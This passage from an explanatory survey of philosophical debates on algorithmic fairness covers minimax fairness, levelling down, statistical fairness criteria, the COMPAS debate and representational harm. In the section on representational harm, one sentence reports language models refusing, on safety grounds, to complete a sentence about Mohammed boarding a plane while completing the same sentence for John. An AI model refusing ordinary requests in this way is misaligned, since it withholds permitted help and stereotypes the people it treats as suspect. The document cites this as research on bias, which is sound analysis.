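| 5 | Options labelled only "Principle A" and "Principle B" | 235 | No significant effect |

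The researchers then gave participants a new field and asked them to choose again. In study 2, some people who had chosen to help the disadvantaged now stood to lose by it. Among them, 66% of those who had first chosen behind the veil kept their choice, compared with 30% of those who had chosen without it. The veil did not make people more likely to keep the other principle, which 29% kept after choosing behind the veil and 33% kept after choosing without it.

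Weidinger and colleagues conclude that the veil prompts people to think about fairness. In study 1, mentioning fairness when explaining a choice accounted for 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, while attitude to risk accounted for 6.5%. But participants gave their explanations after choosing, so some may have been justifying a choice they had made for other reasons.

Study 5 suggests that the wording matters. The usual label for the first option mentioned the "most disadvantaged", which may have reminded people of fairness. But with about 235 participants, the study could have missed a modest effect.

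The experiments also offered only two options, so they cannot show that people prefer the difference principle to a compromise. In an older experiment by Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer, groups choosing behind a veil tended to favour maximising overall income while guaranteeing everyone a minimum. With a minimum of 25, that rule would select the third economic system, which Rawls rejects. *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues, 2026) repeated this experiment with groups of AI agents. The agents favoured the same compromise and agreed on it much more often than people had. Their judgements depended on the language model and on the language used to describe their personas, so they are weak evidence of what people would choose.

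### Minimax fairness

In machine learning, the borrowed principle usually concerns errors. Martinez and colleagues proposed in 2020 that a model should make the error rate of the worst-served group as low as possible. Let ε_k(h) be the share of people in group k for whom model h is wrong. The objective is

min_h max_k ε_k(h),

which means finding the model whose highest group error is lowest. This is maximin applied to losses instead of gains, hence the name minimax fairness.

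Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, solve the problem as a game between a "learner" and a "regulator". Each group starts with a weight equal to its share of the population. In each round, the learner finds the model with the lowest weighted error, and the regulator then multiplies each group's weight by exp(η × ε_k), where ε_k is the group's error and η sets the size of the step. Groups with higher error count for more in the next round. After many rounds, the final model makes each decision using a model picked at random from those rounds.

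An example shows how this differs from equalising errors. A firm has 100 applicants from each group and is not allowed to use group membership. It knows only their results on a test, and some applicants did not take it.

| Applicants | Qualified in group A | Qualified in group B |
|---|---|---|
| High score | 36 of 40 | 28 of 40 |
| Low score | 4 of 40 | 12 of 40 |
| No score | 4 of 20 | 12 of 20 |

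It considers three rules.

| Rule | Errors in A | Errors in B |
|---|---|---|
| Select high scorers only | 12 | 36 |
| Also select everyone with no score | 24 | 32 |
| Also select half of the low scorers at random | 40 | 40 |

The first rule makes the fewest errors overall. The second is the minimax solution, which doubles the errors in A to prevent four in B. The third has the lowest error rate of any rule that treats the groups equally, but it is worse for both groups than either of the other rules. The test is more accurate for A than for B, so the firm can close the remaining gap only by partly ignoring the test, which also harms B.

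If the firm could use a separate rule for each group, it could reduce errors to 12 in A and 32 in B. Equality would then require 20 extra errors in A, with no benefit to B.

Diana and colleagues found the same pattern in the COMPAS data on reoffending. Their minimax model was wrong for about 32.5% of the worst-served group and for as few as 29.5% of people in other groups. A model trained to equalise errors was wrong for 38% to 39% of every group. They measured these rates on the training data, and neither method is guaranteed to find the best model for yes-or-no predictions, so the size of the gap may differ for new defendants. An exact minimax solution, however, never has a higher error rate for any group than a model with equal errors, because the equal rate cannot be lower than the minimax solution's highest group error rate.

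With more than two groups, minimax fairness does not specify how to treat those who are not worst off. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (2021) proposes minimising the highest group error first, then the second highest, and so on. Diana and colleagues instead set a limit on every group's error and minimise overall error within that limit. This approach is essential when only false positives are counted, because a court could bring every group's false positive rate to zero by never flagging anyone. On the COMPAS data, limiting the false positive rate to 5% gave an overall error of 39%, while limiting it to zero gave 44%.

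### The levelling-down objection

The third hiring rule illustrates the levelling-down objection to equality. If equality is valuable in itself, then making the better off worse off without helping anyone else is an improvement in at least one respect. Critics find this absurd: a hospital that diagnoses one group of patients more accurately than another would do no good by misdiagnosing more of the first group.

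Egalitarians can accept the example and deny that it refutes them. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024) report in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* that G. A. Cohen and Larry Temkin defend equality as an account of what justice is before any compromise with other values. On this view, the hospital's extra misdiagnoses would make the distribution fairer but would still be wrong, because patients' health matters more. This is a coherent defence of equality as a value, but it does not justify making equal error rates a strict constraint, because a strict constraint leaves no room for other values.

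A more practical reply is that developers should respond to an unequal model by collecting better data instead of degrading its predictions. Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2022) answer in *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* that better data may still reflect inequalities in society, so developers may still have to choose between degrading the model's predictions and leaving it unequal.

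The objection also assumes that harm to people comes from errors. In the hiring example, the three rules select 40, 60 and 80 people from each group. The third rule's extra errors hurt the firm, but if applicants mainly want an interview, that rule is the best of the three for both groups. Minimax fairness makes most sense where people and institutions both want accuracy, as in medical diagnosis.

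### Social systems and single models

Rawls's difference principle ranks whole economic systems by lifetime shares of primary goods, while minimax training ranks models by their errors on one task. The group with the most errors need not be disadvantaged. If a lender's model predicts worst for people with unusually complex finances, minimax training gives priority to a group that may be rich. The method also has no equivalent of Rawls's rule that liberty and fair opportunity come first.

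Applying the principle to each model separately does not ensure that society as a whole satisfies it. Suppose a city uses one model to allocate school support and another to allocate health care. The city can set each model to give groups A and B 4 units of benefit each, or to benefit them unequally. The unequal school policy gives A 9 and B 3, and the unequal health policy gives A 3 and B 9. Under maximin, the city chooses the equal policy both times, so each group gets 8 units in total, although the two unequal policies together would give each group 12.

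Ulrik Franke called this a missing "aggregation property" in 2024. A response, *If the Difference Principle Won't Make a Real Difference in Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), also argues that following the principle locally is not enough to make society fair. A city council that controls both models could evaluate them together, but an employer usually cannot see what schools and banks are doing. Minimax fairness can still be a sensible rule for a single model, but it needs its own justification.

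### Benefits, claims and patterns

Baumann and colleagues offer a way to state such a justification. Their framework breaks a group fairness criterion into four choices:

1. How much each combination of decision and outcome benefits or harms the person concerned (the utility, U).
2. Which groups, A, to compare.
3. Which people have equal moral claims to the benefit (the "claim differentiator", J), for example because they are equally deserving or equally in need.
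4. Which pattern the benefits should follow.

The quantity to compare is E(U | J = j, A = a), the average benefit to people in group a whose claims are of type j. The standard criteria fit this form, much as they fitted the formulas of Heidari and colleagues. Independence, for instance, is the case where the benefit is selection and everyone has the same claim.

Stating the assumptions behind a fairness criterion makes them easier to challenge. Applying independence to lending, for example, assumes that a loan is equally good for someone who repays it and someone who defaults and loses their home. A bank could instead assign a positive value to repayment and a negative one to default.

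The fourth choice extends the framework beyond Heidari and colleagues' derivations, which all required some kind of equality. Suppose people's claims are equal and a bank can choose among four lending policies.

| Policy | Average benefit in A | Average benefit in B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 3 | 10 | 4 |
| 4 | 13 | 2 |

Equality selects policy 1, and maximin selects policy 2. Prioritarianism gives extra weight to the worse-off group without ignoring the other. If a unit of benefit to that group counts double, the policies score 12, 16, 18 and 17, so policy 3 is best. Sufficientarianism requires only that everyone has enough. If enough means an average of at least 3 for each group, policy 4 is ruled out and the other three are equally acceptable. Adding the two averages would favour policy 4.

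In *Fairness vs Performance*, Wilms and Heitz (2026) used the framework to study how much of its own goal an institution must give up to reach each level of fairness. They proved that the best compromises always apply a threshold to people's probability of success, possibly a different one for each group. With some definitions of benefit, the best compromise is to select the people in a group who are *least* likely to succeed. Decisions can therefore satisfy a pattern between group averages while passing over the individuals with the strongest claims.

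### Departures from an ideal distribution

Hertweck and colleagues think this problem comes from confusing two questions. The first is what each individual should get, which most theories of distributive justice address. The second arises because no real system achieves the ideal distribution, so some people get less than they should. Group fairness criteria, they argue, detect whether these departures fall systematically on one group.

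Hertweck and colleagues recommend measuring both how far a system is from the ideal and who bears the shortfall, because a system can do well on one measure and badly on the other. If a bank grants loans by tossing a coin, both groups do equally well on average, but the bank refuses many people with a good claim to a loan. If a teacher gives every pupil in a small minority a C for work that deserves a B, and marks everyone else correctly, most marks are right but all the mistakes affect that minority.

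This changes how one should translate the other patterns. Suppose everyone needs at least 10 units of food. In one group, 95 people have 10 and five have none, so the average is 9.5. In another, 95 people have 9 and five have 40, so the average is 10.55. If the standard is a group average of at least 10, the second group meets it and the first doesn't, although 95% of the second group have less than they need. Hertweck and colleagues would instead compare the share of each group that has enough. For maximin, they suggest checking whether members of each group are equally likely to be among the worst-off 5% of the whole population.

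They criticise minimax fairness on similar grounds, because a group's average can hide its worst-off members. This is a good objection to averages over race or sex, since a racial group can include both rich and poor people. It is a weaker objection to Rawls, who also compared the average prospects of groups, because his groups were social classes defined by the advantages that his principle distributes, so a rich person could not be among the least advantaged.

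These tests for departures still require equality between groups, so a school could pass them by levelling down, teaching one group worse until the same share of each group learns enough. Hertweck and colleagues discuss an alternative that Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell call "levelling up", which requires every group to reach a minimum rate, such as a true positive rate of 80%. Whether a gap above that minimum is still unjust depends on whether the wrong lies in the harm itself or in its unequal distribution.

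### Local justice and tutoring places

All these methods need an ideal to start from, and theories about the design of society may give a school or hospital little guidance. The political theorist Jon Elster used the term "local justice" for the way such institutions allocate scarce goods by their own rules. *From fair predictions to just decisions?* (2022) applies the idea to algorithms, using four principles from earlier research: equality, desert, need and efficiency.

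Suppose a school has two tutoring places and four candidates.

| Pupil | Expected mark without tutoring | Expected gain from tutoring | Homework completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omar | 35 | 4 | 60% |
| Priya | 45 | 12 | 40% |
| Quinn | 55 | 6 | 95% |
| Ruth | 65 | 9 | 90% |

Equal treatment would mean a lottery in which each pupil has a 50% chance. Need favours Omar and Priya, who have the lowest expected marks. Desert, measured by effort, favours Quinn and Ruth. Efficiency favours Priya and Ruth, who would gain 21 marks between them. Equality of outcomes also favours Omar and Priya, because helping them leaves the final marks closest together.

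Each principle also requires different information. A lottery needs no prediction. To allocate by desert, the school can use the homework records it already has, though these may reflect whether a pupil has a quiet place to study. To allocate by need, it must predict each pupil's marks without tutoring. To allocate by efficiency, it must predict how much tutoring would change each pupil's mark, which is harder because nobody can observe the same pupil both with and without tutoring. A school that ranks pupils by their risk of failing is therefore allocating by need, whether or not it meant to, and the places may not do the most good.

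The same prediction can serve opposite principles. In an example from *From fair predictions to just decisions?*, a university department predicts how often other researchers will cite each person's work. It could offer job interviews to the top 10% on the basis of desert, or career support to the bottom 10% on the basis of need. Overestimating someone's citations would help them in the first case and harm them in the second, so an auditor must know what a prediction is for before deciding which errors are harmful.

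The paper treats fairness as a property of predictions and justice as a property of the rule for allocating a good. It holds that the two never conflict. The distinction is useful because accurate predictions cannot make an unjust rule just. But prediction and allocation are not independent, since the rule determines what the model must predict.

Elster's approach describes how institutions choose their principles, often through bargaining, but does not establish which choice is right. Institutions can also combine principles, such as by weighting them or by using one to break ties left by another. If the school had only one place, it would choose Omar on the basis of need, raising his mark from 35 to 39, or Priya on the basis of efficiency, raising hers from 45 to 57. A prioritarian would choose Omar only if each mark he gained counted for more than three times as much as each mark Priya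 gained.

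## Whether unequal error rates are unfair to anyone

A school that allocates tutoring by need has to predict pupils' marks, and some predictions will be wrong. ProPublica objected that COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, had a much higher false positive rate for Black defendants than for white ones. Several philosophers argue that such a difference in error rates is not, by itself, unfair to anyone.

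### Coins in two rooms

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, considers eleven statistical criteria, including independence, equal error rates, equal predictive values and calibration within groups. The question is whether an algorithm that violates them is unfair to individuals because of the group they belong to. Hedden's argument has three premises:

1. A predictor that knows each person's true chance and uses nothing else is fair to everyone.
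2. Such a predictor can violate every one of these criteria except calibration.
3. If a fair predictor can violate a criterion, that criterion is not necessary for fairness.

It follows that none of the criteria, except perhaps calibration, is necessary for fairness.

An example with coins supports the second premise. Each person has a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads. An organiser sends people to room A or room B at random. The predictor uses the label as the person's score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. Room A has 12 people with a 0.75 chance of heads and 8 with a 0.125 chance. Room B has 10 people with a 0.6 chance and 10 with a 0.4 chance. The table gives the expected results.

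| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins that land heads (base rate) | 50% | 50% |
| Predictions of heads | 60% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Correct when predicting heads | 75% | 60% |
| Correct when predicting tails | 87.5% | 60% |

The predictor violates ten of the eleven criteria, even though the base rates are equal. It makes more mistakes in room B because the coins there are closer to 50/50, which is another case of inframarginality.

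### How far people resemble coins

One objection is that the rooms, unlike real social groups, have no history of oppression. Race and sex also affect how people behave and what their records contain, while being in room B does not affect how a coin lands. Hedden accepts this but replies that one fair case that violates a condition is enough to show that the condition is not necessary for fairness. The argument also works with real people whose records reflect past injustice. If someone sorts them into two rooms at random, a calibrated model may have a different error rate in each room without being unfair to anyone for being in room B.

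This reply refutes the claim that fairness requires equal error rates between any two groups, but not a narrower claim about groups that society has treated unjustly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes a view of this kind to Lazar and Stone, who hold that a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and could be improved without unreasonably worsening predictions for others. Their reasons depend on facts about a particular society, so an example that still uses random rooms cannot refute them.

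Another objection is that real models never know anyone's true chance. Suppose the labels in room B are only averages. Of the ten people labeled 0.6, six have two-headed coins and four have two-tailed ones. Of the ten labeled 0.4, four have two-headed coins and six have two-tailed ones. Every figure in the table stays the same, and the scores are still calibrated, but anyone who looked at both sides of the coins could predict perfectly. People in room B could reasonably complain that nobody had looked at their coins.

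A lender with poor data on one group may be in the same position. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a related problem that Grant calls "evidentiary unfairness": poor people who would repay a loan often cannot show that they differ from those who would not. Hedden accepts that unequal error rates may be evidence of unfairness. The two-headed coins show why an auditor should investigate that evidence even when scores are calibrated.

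A prediction also differs from a decision. A false positive can put a defendant in jail if a court uses the score to decide on detention, but the same mistake benefits them if a city uses the score to offer services. Hedden thinks that such unfairness lies in the decision or in society, and that the remedy often belongs there too. A city that wants to reduce both traffic and inequality can charge all drivers the same congestion fee and cut taxes for low earners. A court can keep an accurate score and apply different thresholds to different groups. Hedden concedes that such remedies may be politically impossible, and that there may then be good reason to change or abandon a fair algorithm. Separate thresholds are already illegal for employment tests in the United States.

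The case for calibration is weaker than the case against the other criteria. Hedden keeps it because the coins do not violate it, and because a score that meant different things in different groups would seem to treat people differently for belonging to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports Lily Hu's objection that everyone belongs to many groups, and a score can be calibrated for some of them but not others. Among people with a score of 0.6, 60% may be qualified in both group A and group B, while 80% of the older people and 40% of the younger people are qualified. Only a perfect score is calibrated for every possible group. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, adds that people do not think a lack of calibration is enough to make an ordinary hiring process unfairly biased.

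### Fair thresholds

Any rule for making decisions exposes people to a risk of error. In *Fairness in Machine Learning: Against False Positive Rate Equality as a Measure of Fairness*, Long (2020) considers a rule fair if its threshold gives proper weight to the harm of each kind of error, regardless of base rates. Everyone should face the same threshold for detention if wrongful detention is equally bad for everyone. But Long sees many reasons to believe that it does more damage to Black defendants and their communities, which may justify a higher threshold for them.

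Calibration matters on this account because miscalibrated scores have the same effect as unequal thresholds. Suppose a score of 8 means an 80% risk of rearrest for white defendants but a 60% risk for Black defendants. A court that detains everyone with an 8 would then detain Black defendants on weaker evidence than white defendants.

Long's main example is a course in which every paper truly deserves either an A or a B. Section 1 has 20 true A papers and 10 true B papers, and section 2 has 10 true A papers and 20 true B papers. The teacher gives 10 Bs in section 1 and 20 in section 2, and 80% of the Bs are correct in each section. So 10% of the true A papers in section 1 (two of 20) get a B, compared with 40% in section 2 (four of 10). Filbert, a student in section 2, wrote one of those four. He can complain about the mistake, but Long argues that he has no complaint of unfairness between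 sections, because a B was just as likely to be wrong in section 1 and he therefore has no reason to wish he had been there.

Whether Filbert has a complaint depends on why the teacher graded section 2 less accurately. The teacher also gives 20 As in section 1, of which 18 are correct, and 10 in section 2, of which only six are. If the true A papers in section 2 were closer to the borderline, Filbert's paper would have got a B in either section, and Long is right that Filbert has no complaint. But if the teacher read section 2's papers less carefully, Filbert would have had a better chance in section 1 and has a complaint. We can't tell from the 40% and the 80% which of these happened.

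Long also argues that equalising false positive rates can lead to bad decisions. If a programme gave money to people at high risk of rearrest, equalising false positive rates in the COMPAS data would mean setting a higher threshold for Black defendants. Some of them would then get nothing while white defendants with the same risk were paid. This is a strong objection to using the criterion for every decision.

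Contrary to Long's claim, a calibrated score and a single threshold do not always produce a higher false positive rate in the group with the higher base rate. In the hiring example, where the selected applicants had calibrated scores of 0.6 or 0.9, a single threshold gave both groups a false positive rate of 20%, even though their base rates were 60% and 30%. So equalising false positive rates does not always require separate thresholds.

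### Error ratios as a warning

Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, rejects equal predictive accuracy as a measure of fairness, because a score's reliability for a group affects what a judge should believe about a defendant, whereas fairness usually concerns what the judge does. Hellman instead compares the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate across groups. A court has to decide how much worse it is to detain a harmless person than to release a dangerous one, and it should give the same answer for everyone. For COMPAS, the ratio was about 1.6 for Black defendants (45% to 28%) and 0.5 for white defendants (23% to 48%).

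Hellman treats such a difference as a reason to suspect unfairness, because the data may be biased or the tool may be compounding an earlier injustice. But she agrees with Hedden that the difference is not itself unfair. Differences in base rates can also change the ratio. In the coin example, it is 3 in room A and 1 in room B, although nobody has done anything wrong.

Hellman's preferred remedy is to make predictions more accurate, and she argues that US law allows more use of race for this purpose than many developers assume. For example, unstable housing might predict reoffending better for white people than for Black people. A model that took race into account could use housing only for white people.

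### Claims and chances

Equal error rates can seem fair because they resemble a lottery. Suppose an organiser knows that 50 men and 100 women are all eligible for a trip but has to leave 30 people behind. A fair lottery would give each person a 20% chance of exclusion, whatever their sex. Long argues that the comparison fails when nobody knows who is eligible, and this uncertainty is why people use predictions.

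Holm (2023), in *The Fairness in Algorithmic Fairness*, develops the comparison using a theory by the philosopher John Broome. Broome holds that fairness requires satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength. A claim is a reason to give someone a good because they are owed it, for instance on the basis of need. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, their claims can be satisfied equally only if neither gets it. A lottery gives them equal chances, which Broome regards as a partial substitute for fairness. Sharadin (2016), in *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents’ Claims*, explains that when people have competing claims to a single good, Broome would weight each person's chance in the lottery by the strength of their claim.

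On Holm's reading, the rival criteria both rest on this idea of fairness but differ on what gives someone a claim. Equal error rates fit the view that claims depend on the true outcome, so that all defendants who will not reoffend have an equal claim to release, while equal predictive values fit the view that claims depend on the prediction. Holm prefers the first view, because it is easier to see why being harmless would give someone a claim to release than why a computer's prediction would.

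Castro and Loi object in *The Fair Chances in Algorithmic Fairness* that a group's error rate does not give any individual member's chances. Most models always give the same answer for the same record. If the hiring screen works this way, each of the 60 qualified applicants from A had a chance of either 0% or 100%, not 80%. Even if the screen is partly random, error rates can be equal between men and women and between Black and white applicants while Black women have worse chances than anyone else.

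Castro, in *Broomean(ish) Algorithmic Fairness?*, tries to rescue the idea. A lottery can be fair even if the laws of physics fix the result in advance, as long as nobody loses for the wrong reason. If a hospital rigs a kidney lottery for a friend of the staff, a losing patient would have won had they been that friend. Castro similarly proposes that a person's result from an algorithm should not depend on anything irrelevant to their claim. This leads back to counterfactual fairness and the dispute over what it means to imagine the same person with a different race.

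Castro also points out that claims can differ in strength. If a city hands out therapy vouchers, someone who would otherwise commit many crimes may have a stronger claim to a voucher than someone who would commit one crime. Equal error rates do not determine how much better the first person's chances of getting a voucher should be.

### Base rates and matched applicants

*Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition* (Eva 2024) defends base-rate tracking, which requires the gap between two groups' average scores to equal the gap between their base rates. Suppose 80 of 100 applicants from A and 20 of 100 from B hold a certificate. In both groups, 70% of the holders and 20% of the others are qualified, so the base rates are 60% for A and 30% for B. If a model gives holders a score of 0.7 and everyone else 0.2, the average scores are 0.6 and 0.3, so the two gaps are equal.

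Now suppose the model gives holders 0.9 and everyone else 0.1. A score still means the same in both groups, but the average scores are 0.74 and 0.26, so the gap has grown from 0.30 to 0.48. Base-rate tracking detects this exaggeration. Fully calibrated scores always pass, because their average in each group equals the base rate. The criterion is therefore most useful for scores that are not probabilities, such as COMPAS ratings, and *Reevaluating COMPAS* applies it to those ratings.

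Eva also requires scores to reflect differences in risk between groups, arguing that it would be unfair to rate two groups as equally risky if they are not. The Stanford Encyclopedia questions whether everyone shares this intuition. Airports scan everyone's bags even though some passengers pose more risk than others, and many people consider this fairer than singling out the riskier ones.

Beigang (2023), in *Reconciling algorithmic fairness criteria*, tries to remove the conflict between criteria by comparing only people who are alike in everything except group membership. Suppose the firm selects everyone with a certificate. The true positive rate is 93% in A and 47% in B, and the false positive rate is 60% in A and 9% in B. An auditor could instead match the 20 holders from B with 20 holders from A, and the 20 non-holders from A with 20 non-holders from B. Each matched group of 40 has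 18 qualified people (45%), so the base rates are equal and the criteria no longer conflict. In both groups, the true positive rate is 78%, the false positive rate is 27%, and 70% of those selected are qualified.

Matching shows that the firm treats similar applicants alike, but it leaves out 60 people from each group. In B, all 60 lack a certificate. If the course had refused to admit people from B, these 60 would have the strongest complaint, and matching would hide it. The Stanford Encyclopedia raises the related problem that Beigang's method assumes one can separate race from the traits that go with it, but Kohler-Hausmann and Hu deny that this is possible.

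### A single procedural criterion

Hinsch (2026) argues in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination* that equal predictive values are the only formal criterion of procedural fairness. People from every group should face the same risk of an unjustified disadvantage. An estimate of that risk should use all the available evidence, including how the model classified the person. A false positive rate is instead conditioned on the person's true outcome, which the decision maker does not know. An airline passenger who knows he is not carrying a bomb can use the airport's false positive rate to work out his own risk of a false alarm. The security staff do not know this about him, and Hinsch sees no general duty for them to act as if they did.

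Hinsch treats unequal error rates as a possible problem of distributive justice, which further requires that the burdens on individuals be proportionate and compatible with a just distribution in society as a whole. For example, a low credit rating for frequent moves may do much more damage to a poor person than to a well-paid professional. A single procedural criterion would also discourage what Hinsch calls "fairness shopping", where developers choose whichever criterion suits their business.

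The coins are also a counterexample to this criterion. A prediction of heads is correct more often in room A than in room B, even though the predictor treats everyone with the same label alike. Hinsch's argument about evidence is more convincing for scores than for yes-or-no classifications, and for scores it supports something close to the calibration that Hedden and Long accept.

### The hiring example under each account

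These accounts reach different conclusions about the original screen, which passes 80% of qualified applicants and 20% of unqualified ones in both groups.

| Account | What matters | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Hedden | Calibrated scores | No sign of unfairness if the scores are calibrated |
| Long | Calibrated scores and suitable thresholds | Fair if, in addition, errors are equally costly for both groups |
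| Hellman | Ratio of false positive to false negative rate, which is 1 in both groups | No warning sign |
| Holm | Equal chances for people with equal claims | Fair if being qualified is what gives someone a claim |
| Castro | Whether anyone's result depends on an irrelevant attribute | Impossible to tell from the rates |
| Eva | Gap in average scores, compared with the base-rate gap of 0.30 | Calibrated scores pass, but the decisions do not |
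| Beigang | Rates among matched applicants | Impossible to tell from the rates |
| Hinsch | Equal predictive values | Unfair to group A |

Hinsch's criterion counts against the screen because the disadvantage in hiring is rejection. Among rejected applicants, 27% of those from A are qualified, compared with 10% of those from B. By this criterion, the screen discriminates against A, the group with the higher share of qualified applicants. Eva's criterion is meant for scores, but it can be applied to decisions if selection counts as 1 and rejection as 0. The average is then 0.56 for A and 0.38 for B, and the gap of 0.18 is smaller than the difference in base rates.

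Only Hellman and Holm count the equal error rates in the screen's favour. To reach a firm conclusion, most of the others would need to know how the firm produced the scores, how much a mistake harms an applicant, or why fewer people from B are qualified.

### Similarity between individuals

Dwork and colleagues' individual fairness, which requires a model to treat similar people similarly, is an alternative to comparing group rates, which may conceal individuals' chances. In 2021 the philosopher Will Fleisher objected that measuring similarity already requires the moral judgement that the measure was meant to supply. Suppose two applicants have the same grades, but one worked night shifts to pay for university. Anyone who decides how similar they are must first decide whether that hardship should count. Individual fairness can make a model apply that decision consistently, but it doesn't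 justify the decision.

Dwork and colleagues suggested that machine learning could help construct the similarity measure. Eva replies that this starts a regress. If a second algorithm determines which traits make people similar, someone must check that algorithm for fairness, and using individual fairness to do so would require another similarity measure. Several algorithms may also be equally accurate but rely on different traits, with no principled way to choose between them.

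Eva thinks base-rate tracking avoids the problem because it compares groups by their base rates alone. But someone still has to choose the outcome whose base rate matters, and the records of that outcome may be biased.

Binns thinks that individual and group fairness only appear to conflict, because either kind of measure can express the same moral view. Suppose an admissions office believes that disadvantage lowers group B's SAT scores by an average of 100 points. It could treat an applicant from B with 1,500 points as similar to one from A with 1,600, or require equal selection rates. If it believes that the gap results from people's own choices, it could compare unadjusted scores or require equal calibration. On this view, the real disagreement is about what caused the gap.

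Binns is right that choosing an individual measure does not avoid this disagreement. But two measures based on the same belief may still select different people. Adding 100 points to the score of everyone in B produces equal selection rates only if 100 points is the whole difference between the groups. The 100 points is also an average, so an applicant from B whose parents paid for a private tutor gets the extra points, while an applicant from A who worked nights does not. If the tutored applicant gets the last place, the applicant from A could accept everything the office believes about the two groups and still object to the decision.

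## Social standing, structural injustice and fair procedure

Theories about who should get goods such as university places and loans do not capture every complaint. An applicant may be admitted and still object that the university portrays people like her as charity cases, or that nobody would explain how it reached its decision. Some philosophers and social scientists therefore also judge institutions by how they affect people's social standing and how they make decisions.

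### Relational equality and structural injustice

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argued in 1999 that the point of equality is for people to live together as equals, with nobody ranked as superior or inferior. This ideal is called relational equality, as distinct from distributive equality, which concerns people's shares of goods such as income and opportunity. Kong explains that Anderson objects to three kinds of hierarchy. In a hierarchy of esteem, widely accepted stereotypes mark some groups as deserving contempt. In a hierarchy of standing, institutions routinely give some groups' interests less weight. In a hierarchy of domination, some people hold arbitrary, unaccountable power over others.

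Iris Marion Young, another philosopher, asked how such hierarchies persist when few people intend them. She used the term structural injustice for cases where the ordinary activities of many people combine to keep a group at a disadvantage, without any particular culprit. As an example, Kong discusses a study of Uber that attributed the pay gap between male and female drivers to experience, speed and location, and concluded that neither the algorithm nor customers discriminated. Barocas and colleagues objected that harassment by customers may lead women to leave the platform sooner, and that women may also face more disapproval for driving fast and avoid some profitable areas for safety. A pay formula that treats every driver alike would then turn these disadvantages into lower pay. The objection is plausible, but the study did not examine these factors, so it does not show how much of the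 gap they explain.

Kasirzadeh (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Structural Injustice*, imagines Mandy, a low-paid single mother in a city where a technology company's well-paid staff have driven up housing costs. Her landlord evicts her to renovate and charge more. Under public pressure, the company offers low-interest loans through an algorithm that satisfies a fairness criterion. Mandy gets the maximum loan but still cannot afford the city's rents, so she will probably fall into debt. Kasirzadeh concludes that the fairness of such an algorithm has moral force only in light of the wider injustices it is part of.

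Under Baumann and colleagues' framework, the company could have counted a loan the borrower couldn't repay as a harm, but no rule for allocating loans would lower the rents. Kasirzadeh draws here on Young's forward-looking idea of responsibility, in which people who take part in an unjust structure share a duty to change it, even if they are not to blame. The loan criterion is still relevant, since Mandy would have had a further complaint if the company had refused her because she was a woman.

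Not everyone would call Mandy's situation unjust. *Mapping justice as a plural and contested concept in human-computer interaction* (Rydenfelt and Nelimarkka, 2026) distinguishes six conceptions of justice and places structural injustice within only one of them. On the capitalist conception, a just distribution is whatever results from a free market, so high rents need not be unjust. A developer who adopts Young's concept is therefore taking a side in a political dispute.

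### Allocative and representational harm

Kate Crawford's 2017 distinction between allocative and representational harm applies these ideas to computer models. A model causes allocative harm when it withholds opportunities or resources from a group. It causes representational harm when it reinforces a group's low status, for example by how it portrays the group's members. Kong divides representational harm into four overlapping kinds.

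| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Stereotyping | Translation software turns "She is a doctor" into Turkish, which has gender-neutral pronouns, and back into "He is a doctor" |
| Demeaning | Asked for a story about an unsolved murder, a Pakistani and a Canadian, South Korean language models consistently made the Pakistani the culprit |
| Erasing | Face recognition works poorly for Black women |
| Reifying (treating a social category as natural and fixed) | Airport scanners that recognise only male and female bodies set off alarms for nonbinary passengers |

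Kong argues that distributive equality cannot explain why stereotyping is wrong. A stereotype need not be false, since most chief executives are men. The translation error may not deprive any woman of a job, although such errors may discourage girls from some careers. Kong argues that the output is wrongful because it supports a hierarchy in which women have less esteem than men.

A defender of distributive equality could reply that respect is also a good, and that the model gives women less than their share. Kong answers that esteem and standing are relations between people, so they can't be divided into shares. Kong also argues that everyone should get equal respect because all people are moral equals, which is already the principle behind relational equality.

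The first answer is a good reply to developers who try to fix stereotyping by equalising numbers. An image generator might show equal numbers of light- and dark-skinned lawyers, and of light- and dark-skinned criminals. But if it tends to depict shoplifters as poor South Asian women, replacing them with rich white men does little to improve how it portrays South Asian women. Removing negative portrayals can also fail. Kong cites research in which language models refused, on safety grounds, to complete a sentence about Mohammed getting into a plane, but completed it with a flight to Hawaii when the passenger was called John.

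Neither answer refutes a subtler distributive theory. Rawls counted the "social bases of self-respect" among the primary goods. These are features of institutions that support people's sense of their own worth, and a society can provide them to some groups and not to others. On this view, a developer should equalise a model's effects on people's standing, not the number of flattering pictures. Standing can be compared even though it is a relation, just as we can say who is ahead in a queue. Kong's second answer would also apply to equal opportunity, which Kong classes as distributive, because most arguments for equal opportunity also rest on the belief that people are moral equals. The argument does establish that counting outputs is not enough to recognise a representational harm, because an auditor must also know which groups a society already looks down on.

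Kong would keep distributive equality as an ideal, because models also deprive people of jobs and income. Even together, the two ideals would not cover every wrong. For example, a judge who refused parole to everyone, whatever the facts of the case, would treat all prisoners equally but still wrong them.

### Ideals in an unjust world

That judge is an example from Fazelpour and Lipton's *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020). They think fairness research has borrowed a questionable method, ideal theory, from political philosophy. Ideal theorists describe a perfectly just society and measure the real one against it. Non-ideal theorists start from an actual complaint and ask what causes the problem, what would reduce it and who ought to act. Fazelpour and Lipton regard most work on fairness criteria as small-scale ideal theory, because researchers imagine a world in which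 some rate is equal across groups, measure how far a model is from it, and alter the model to close the gap.

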